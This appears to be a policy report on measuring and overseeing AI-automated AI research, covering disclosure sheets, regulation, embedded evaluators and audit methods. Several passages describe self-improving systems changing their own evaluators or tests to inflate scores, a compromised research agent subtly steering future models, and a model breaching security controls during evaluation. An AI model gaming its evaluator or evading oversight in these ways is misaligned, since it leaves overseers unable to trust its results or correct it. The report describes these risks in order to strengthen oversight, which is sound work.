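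### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than the index shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

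METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and individual productivity differs from the speed of a whole company. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

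Redwood Research roughly estimates that if AI in effect made all of a company's staff work four times as fast, AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. If the relation between the speed of labour and the speed of progress follows a power law, the factor of 1.7 due to AI in METR's central estimate would require staff to work about 3.5 times as fast. If they worked twelve times as fast, progress would go about 2.7 times as fast, which is more than METR's central estimate but within the range that would not surprise METR. The effect may therefore be large even if the polls exaggerate it several times over.

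Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This is an actual count, but more code is not the same as more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. He assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before. If agents use twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is really fourfold.

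### Agents and people on the same research problem

All these figures describe ordinary work at the laboratories. Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers is closer to a controlled test. It follows *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an April project by Anthropic on whether language models could help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than people.

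In the August experiment, Claude agents developed, tested and revised post-training methods to correct ten alignment failures, meaning ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions. The failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the agents found methods that improved scores on the target benchmarks for all ten failures without making the models less capable.

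Anthropic then made three checks. The best methods also worked on alignment benchmarks that it had withheld from the agents. They worked in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely fitted the target benchmarks. They are better evidence than most published self-improvement studies provide, although Anthropic both ran and evaluated the experiment.

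Anthropic also compared the agents with experienced human researchers, measuring how much of the gap between the starting model and a perfect score each method closed. On deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers' method closed 20%.

The difference is large, but it may come from agents testing more ideas rather than having better ones. Anthropic attributes the agents' result to iterative testing and, in its full paper, describes the human side of the comparison as "ideas from experienced researchers". Suppose that people and agents had equally good ideas, which closed 20% of the gap on average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the agents tried 100 ideas and kept the best, that one would be expected to close about 70% of the gap. The method would still be useful, and running 100 trials cheaply is a real advantage of agents. But showing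 that agents are better researchers would require giving people the same number of trials and the same compute.

People also made some of the most important choices, including which ten failures to study and which models to correct. The target benchmarks gave the agents a score to work towards, so their task resembled the well-specified problems on which agents also do best in outside tests. The agents did not have to decide that a new kind of misbehaviour matters or work out how to measure it.

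The corrected models did better on withheld tests, which supports the claim that the agents improved them. The experiment did not test whether Claude became better at research, since the agents were improving other models. Anthropic could test that by giving an older and a newer Claude the same ten failures, starting models and budget. Unlike the index and the staff polls, this would compare the two from the same starting point, without relying on anyone's estimate of how much AI had helped.

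## Who should be told what, and who could check it?

Readers have to take much of METR's assessment of Anthropic on trust, and they know even less about companies that have hosted no such assessment. Toner and colleagues say the evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Sarma and colleagues say laboratories do not systematically report how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, how much research AI does, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements in models.

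A standard disclosure sheet would make omissions easier to notice than they are in a blog post, because missing information would leave a blank line. It would also let a laboratory show different amounts of detail to different readers.

### A sheet for one run

Chen and colleagues propose a reporting standard that depends on the claim. Every study should state its claim and scope, what carries over between rounds, and which tests and graders it used for development and for the audit. It should also report how it chose the reported checkpoint, how many candidates and seeds it tried and at what cost, and any human repairs or changes to the evaluator.

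The sheet below adds to that standard what a reader needs when a developer says that a run was autonomous. Its entries are for the training-program loop and include both runs from the intervention log. The research lead compared the two runs' final scores and published the higher one. The first run's figures are invented, on the assumption that it cost as much as the second.

| Item | Entry | What goes beyond Chen and colleagues |
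|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Product claim only: after one hour of training on one chip, the final program's model answers more questions of the stated kind | – |
| What changed | The training program and the agent's notes; the agent's model and standing instructions stayed fixed | – |
| Final test | 2,000 questions, kept by a custodian; 40% at the start, 46% at the end; scores used to choose between two runs | The custodian, a published hash, a record of every use |
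| Grader | A separately written script; 4 errors in 400 checked answers from the first model, 5 in 400 from the last | Error rates for each system |
| Runs and candidates | Two full runs, ending at 43% and 46%; 60 edits, 7 promoted | Abandoned runs, counted from the first attempt |
| Compute | 93 chip-hours and 204 million tokens, costing $930 | A check against the scheduler's total |
| Borrowed capability | One version of a commercial model as the agent; a first program that people wrote; no web access | The whole item |
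| Human interventions | Four: a restart, a suggestion to try smaller batches, $100 of extra budget, the choice of run; 30 staff hours in all | Everything except repairs |
| Changes to the evaluator | None | – |

The entry for the final test shows that 46% is a selection score, a fault that the two headline scores would have hidden. The laboratory could report the average gain of both runs, 4.5 points, or ask the custodian to test the chosen program on new questions.

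The scope line deserves more care than it usually gets. Chen and colleagues cite HELIX as an example. The study's title refers to the model and its scaffold evolving together, but according to its limitations section, the study does not train an updated model. Someone who read only the title would credit the system with an ability that nobody tested.

The line on runs matters because the last system is often not the best one. In RSIBench-Data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one. A developer who reports the best checkpoint is therefore often describing a better system than the one the loop ends with. Another study, MedForge-RSI, fixed its configurations in advance and found that the best result from a single run often did not recur with other seeds.

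An entry of "None" for changes to the evaluator is useful because such changes are common. In 14 of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census, the system changes its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests, and eight of those studies report no fixed external reference for the changes. The standard calls for a record of what changed, why, who authorised it, and how the system scored before and after on a fixed reference. Replacing hard questions with easy ones would raise the development score but not the reference score.

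A developer who makes a process claim has to add more.

| Further claim | What the sheet adds |
|---|---|
| Accumulation | Audited and development scores at rounds chosen in advance |
| Repeatability | Audited results from at least two full runs, their spread, and the quantity estimated, such as the average gain |
| Improver gain | A same-start comparison at a matched budget, with its uncertainty |
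| Compounding | A series of such comparisons, the quantity that is supposed to grow, and the total cost |

The two runs in the example meet the minimum for reporting repeatability, but two results, gains of three and six points, are far too few to estimate how reliable the loop is. A laboratory that cannot afford more runs should limit its claim to the run it made. If a same-start comparison is inconclusive, the laboratory should report that on the sheet, since an uncertain result is more informative than no test.

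### Who should see each item

The laboratory in the example could publish nearly everything, because the experiment is small and the model is weak. A frontier laboratory would have better reasons to withhold some information. The public needs enough detail to judge what the claim means and how strong the evidence is. An auditor, working under a confidentiality agreement, needs enough access to check whether the entries are true. A regulator needs the auditor's findings and any information that might call for action.

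| Item | Public | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | In full | The plan written before the run | In full |
| What changed | Which parts changed | The files before and after | Changes that weaken safeguards |
| Final test | Custody, number of uses and results; questions once retired | The questions | Results on dangerous capabilities |
| Grader | Type and error rates | Code and checked answers | Faults in safety tests |
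| Runs and candidates | Counts and the selection rule | Every run and candidate | Unexplained missing runs |
| Compute | A broad band, and the ratio to any comparison | The full log | Exact totals and the AI-directed share |
| Borrowed capability | Models and main data sources | Versions, data and access records | Use of unreleased models |
| Human interventions | Counts by type, staff hours | The full log | Steps that nobody can review or stop |
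| Changes to the evaluator | What changed, with reference scores | Old and new versions | Changes to safety tests |

The public column should include at least one item that the company would prefer to omit. If the company alone decides what is sensitive, it can publish the score and classify the failed runs as confidential. Agreeing on a fixed disclosure form before anyone knows the results makes this harder.

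### Reasons to hold things back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

Companies may want to withhold more than commercial secrecy justifies. The laboratory in the example can disclose that it tried 60 edits in two runs without publishing the edits themselves. Compute is harder to disclose, since a rival might learn from an exact total how large an experiment has to be before it works. But readers need only the ratio between the two budgets to judge whether a comparison was fair, and a broad range for the total is enough to show whether a project cost thousands of dollars or millions.

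The security argument is stronger. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. A complete log of an agent's work would show an attacker its tools and permissions, so the log should not be public. But Sarma and colleagues also warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems, which is a good reason to let a person outside the development team read the log.

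Publishing test questions spoils them for later use, but this justifies only a delay until the custodian retires them.

Publication might also speed up the race between companies, because a company that sees a rival's research accelerating may decide to automate faster. When OpenAI released its first figures on research acceleration, one of the staff involved asked readers which graphs had done more good than harm. But OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a lack of shared measurements could also intensify competition. Nobody has measured either effect. A reasonable compromise would be to give the figures to a regulator at once and to the public a few months later.

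Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement about an intelligence explosion, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. They still want better indicators. With the sheet, readers could answer smaller questions that now go unanswered, such as whether a company is reporting its only run or its best of twenty, but they could not tell whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

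### What the rules and promises cover

Most rules for frontier AI were first written to address the risks of released models. A system that does research inside a laboratory may affect the public only through the later models it helps build, so it is important to ask whether each rule covers such a system.

| Measure | Status up to December 2026 | Research use inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Covered as a source of catastrophic risk |
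| New York's RAISE Act | Law, taking effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably covered in a similar way |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State measure that OpenAI supports | Covered if it follows California on this point |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code linked to the AI Act | Partly covered |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Depends on what the auditor examines |
| Anthropic's pledge to host evaluators | Begun in October | Covered, including training |
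| OpenAI's pledge to host evaluators | Still a promise in mid-October | Would be covered on the same terms |
| OpenAI's federal blueprint | Proposal | Covered by periodic assessments |

SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to address catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state. But a company could comply without disclosing how well its improvement loop works, how many runs it made or who had the ideas.

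New York's act takes effect in January, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI describes the California, New York and Illinois measures as sharing common requirements, so they are likely to cover internal use in similar ways, though their wording may differ on some points.

The European code lists automating AI research among the capabilities that can create systemic risk. The duties behind the code apply to models that companies place on the European market, so a model used only inside the laboratory may fall outside them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the California law and the European code, and covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These categories are based on the harms a model might cause and do not correspond to the items on the disclosure sheet.

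Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that the first transparency mandates did not focus on indicators of automated AI research. The gap remained in September, when OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". It promised to keep publishing its own figures without such a requirement, subject to security and the protection of proprietary information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants regulators to make laboratories publish their progress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki would make the laboratories' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

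OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, contains the most detailed plan. It proposes two checks, and only the second would reliably cover a research agent. First, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. This would miss a model that the company keeps for its own research. Second, independent assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine frontier developers, with recursive self-improvement and highly capable internal deployments among their first priorities. Companies would share their measurements with CAISI, and the assessors would check those measurements and send CAISI their findings.

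Under the blueprint, public reports would have "appropriate redactions", but it does not specify who decides what is appropriate. Its incident-reporting rule covers deployed models, so it would not clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face a month later, which happened during an evaluation. After the attack, Lehane (2026) changed OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supporting mandatory notice to affected organisations when a model breaks through their security controls during development or evaluation.

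The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the blueprint for presenting a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites as a list of obligations. Comparable transparency reports are one example, because governments would have to agree on definitions like those in the sheet before they could require comparable figures. If one company counts every abandoned run and another counts only the run it publishes, comparing their reports will mislead readers.

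OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, extended the plan to other countries. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the proposal includes common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI does not intend them as a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval, so a worrying measurement would lead to a review but not automatically to a halt.

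RAND, the research organisation that published Sarma and colleagues' paper, also offers policy options designed to work across a range of possible rates of progress. The sheet describes one run, so the three gaps RAND identifies, which describe a whole company, would be sensible additions to a regulator's copy.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

According to Anthropic's summary, the White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A commitment to work with auditors does not by itself determine what they may see. One company could open its training records while another offered only its finished models, and both could say they had kept the commitment.

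Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific pledge in an essay published the same month. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which gives embedded evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's and asks them to help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. That wording clearly includes AI used for research.

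Anthropic began carrying out the pledge on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but they see less. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI had promised a similar arrangement.

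Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details with the evaluators, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

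These categories sound narrow, yet most of the best evidence was removed from METR's November assessment. Older terms may have applied, since METR's 11 weeks of work must have begun before the October announcement. Or the categories may be broader in practice than they sound. Publishing the number of removals in each category would help readers tell which explanation is right.

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This last problem seems the most serious, because better staffing and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not fix it. An evaluator that can lose access by causing trouble has a reason to be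 cautious, even if it never acts on that reason.

Laws could make such access harder to withdraw. In September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills that the legislature had passed but the governor had not yet signed. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set rules on registration, independence and transparency for AI auditors. Designating assessors and regulating auditors would not by itself give an assessor the right to enter a laboratory, so laboratories would still need a separate legal duty to grant access.

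### What an evaluator would need to check the sheet

An evaluator with an office and a laptop can read what the laboratory has recorded. To check the sheet, the evaluator also needs to know that the record is complete, choose what to test, and repeat some of the work.

Start with the logs. The laboratory should not be able to change the compute and intervention logs after it knows the result. It can link the entries by giving each one a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

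hₖ = H(entryₖ, hₖ₋₁).

At the end of each day, the laboratory sends the latest hash to the evaluator. If someone later deletes the researcher's suggestion about smaller batches, every hash after that entry changes and no longer matches the evaluator's copy. The hashes can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the evaluator also has to compare the log with records from other systems, such as the scheduler, the model provider's bills and the accounts that staff use to change files.

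A small team can't read every entry in a frontier laboratory's logs, but checking a random sample gives a known amount of assurance. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit such a company and describes the likely result as "sampling error dressed up as assurance". If 5% of the entries are false, however, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If only one entry in a thousand is false, the chance is about 6%. Random checks can therefore reveal careless record-keeping, but they will probably miss a single hidden intervention that produced most of the gain. Evaluators should spend part of their time on the entries that matter most, such as those recording large jumps in the score or the choice of which run to publish.

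The evaluator also needs to choose the test. If the laboratory chooses, it can show its best project and avoid questions that would expose known weaknesses. It would be better for the laboratory to register every run when it starts and for the evaluator to select some of them at random. The evaluator would then choose the final tasks after the systems are frozen, within the scope the laboratory declared. The evaluator should be able to run these tasks on machines that the development team cannot monitor.

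EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would reduce the need to trust one embedded team, because an evaluator with no ties to METR could rerun them on the same frozen systems if METR wrote down its procedure precisely enough.

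Finally, the evaluator needs compute. In the training-program example, it could check the product claim by retraining the final program five times, for about $34. Rerunning the full loop five times, with five training runs of each resulting program, would cost about $2,200, more than twice the $930 the laboratory spent on compute for its own two runs.

A cheaper check is to restart the loop from a round the evaluator picks and let it continue. Five restarts of five rounds each would cost about $340. If the original run gained three points between rounds 10 and 15 and the restarts from round 10 gained almost nothing, either the original run was lucky or it received help that is missing from the log. This check would not show whether the whole loop is repeatable, because every restart builds on the same first ten rounds. It also requires the laboratory to keep the saved states and access to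 the exact version of the agent's model, which a commercial provider may withdraw.

An evaluator may be unable to rerun a frontier project in full even once. The evaluator could still replay randomly chosen rounds and rerun the whole loop on a smaller model, if the laboratory set aside the compute before the project began. If the evaluator has to ask for chips after finding something suspicious, the laboratory can delay the check by saying they are all in use.
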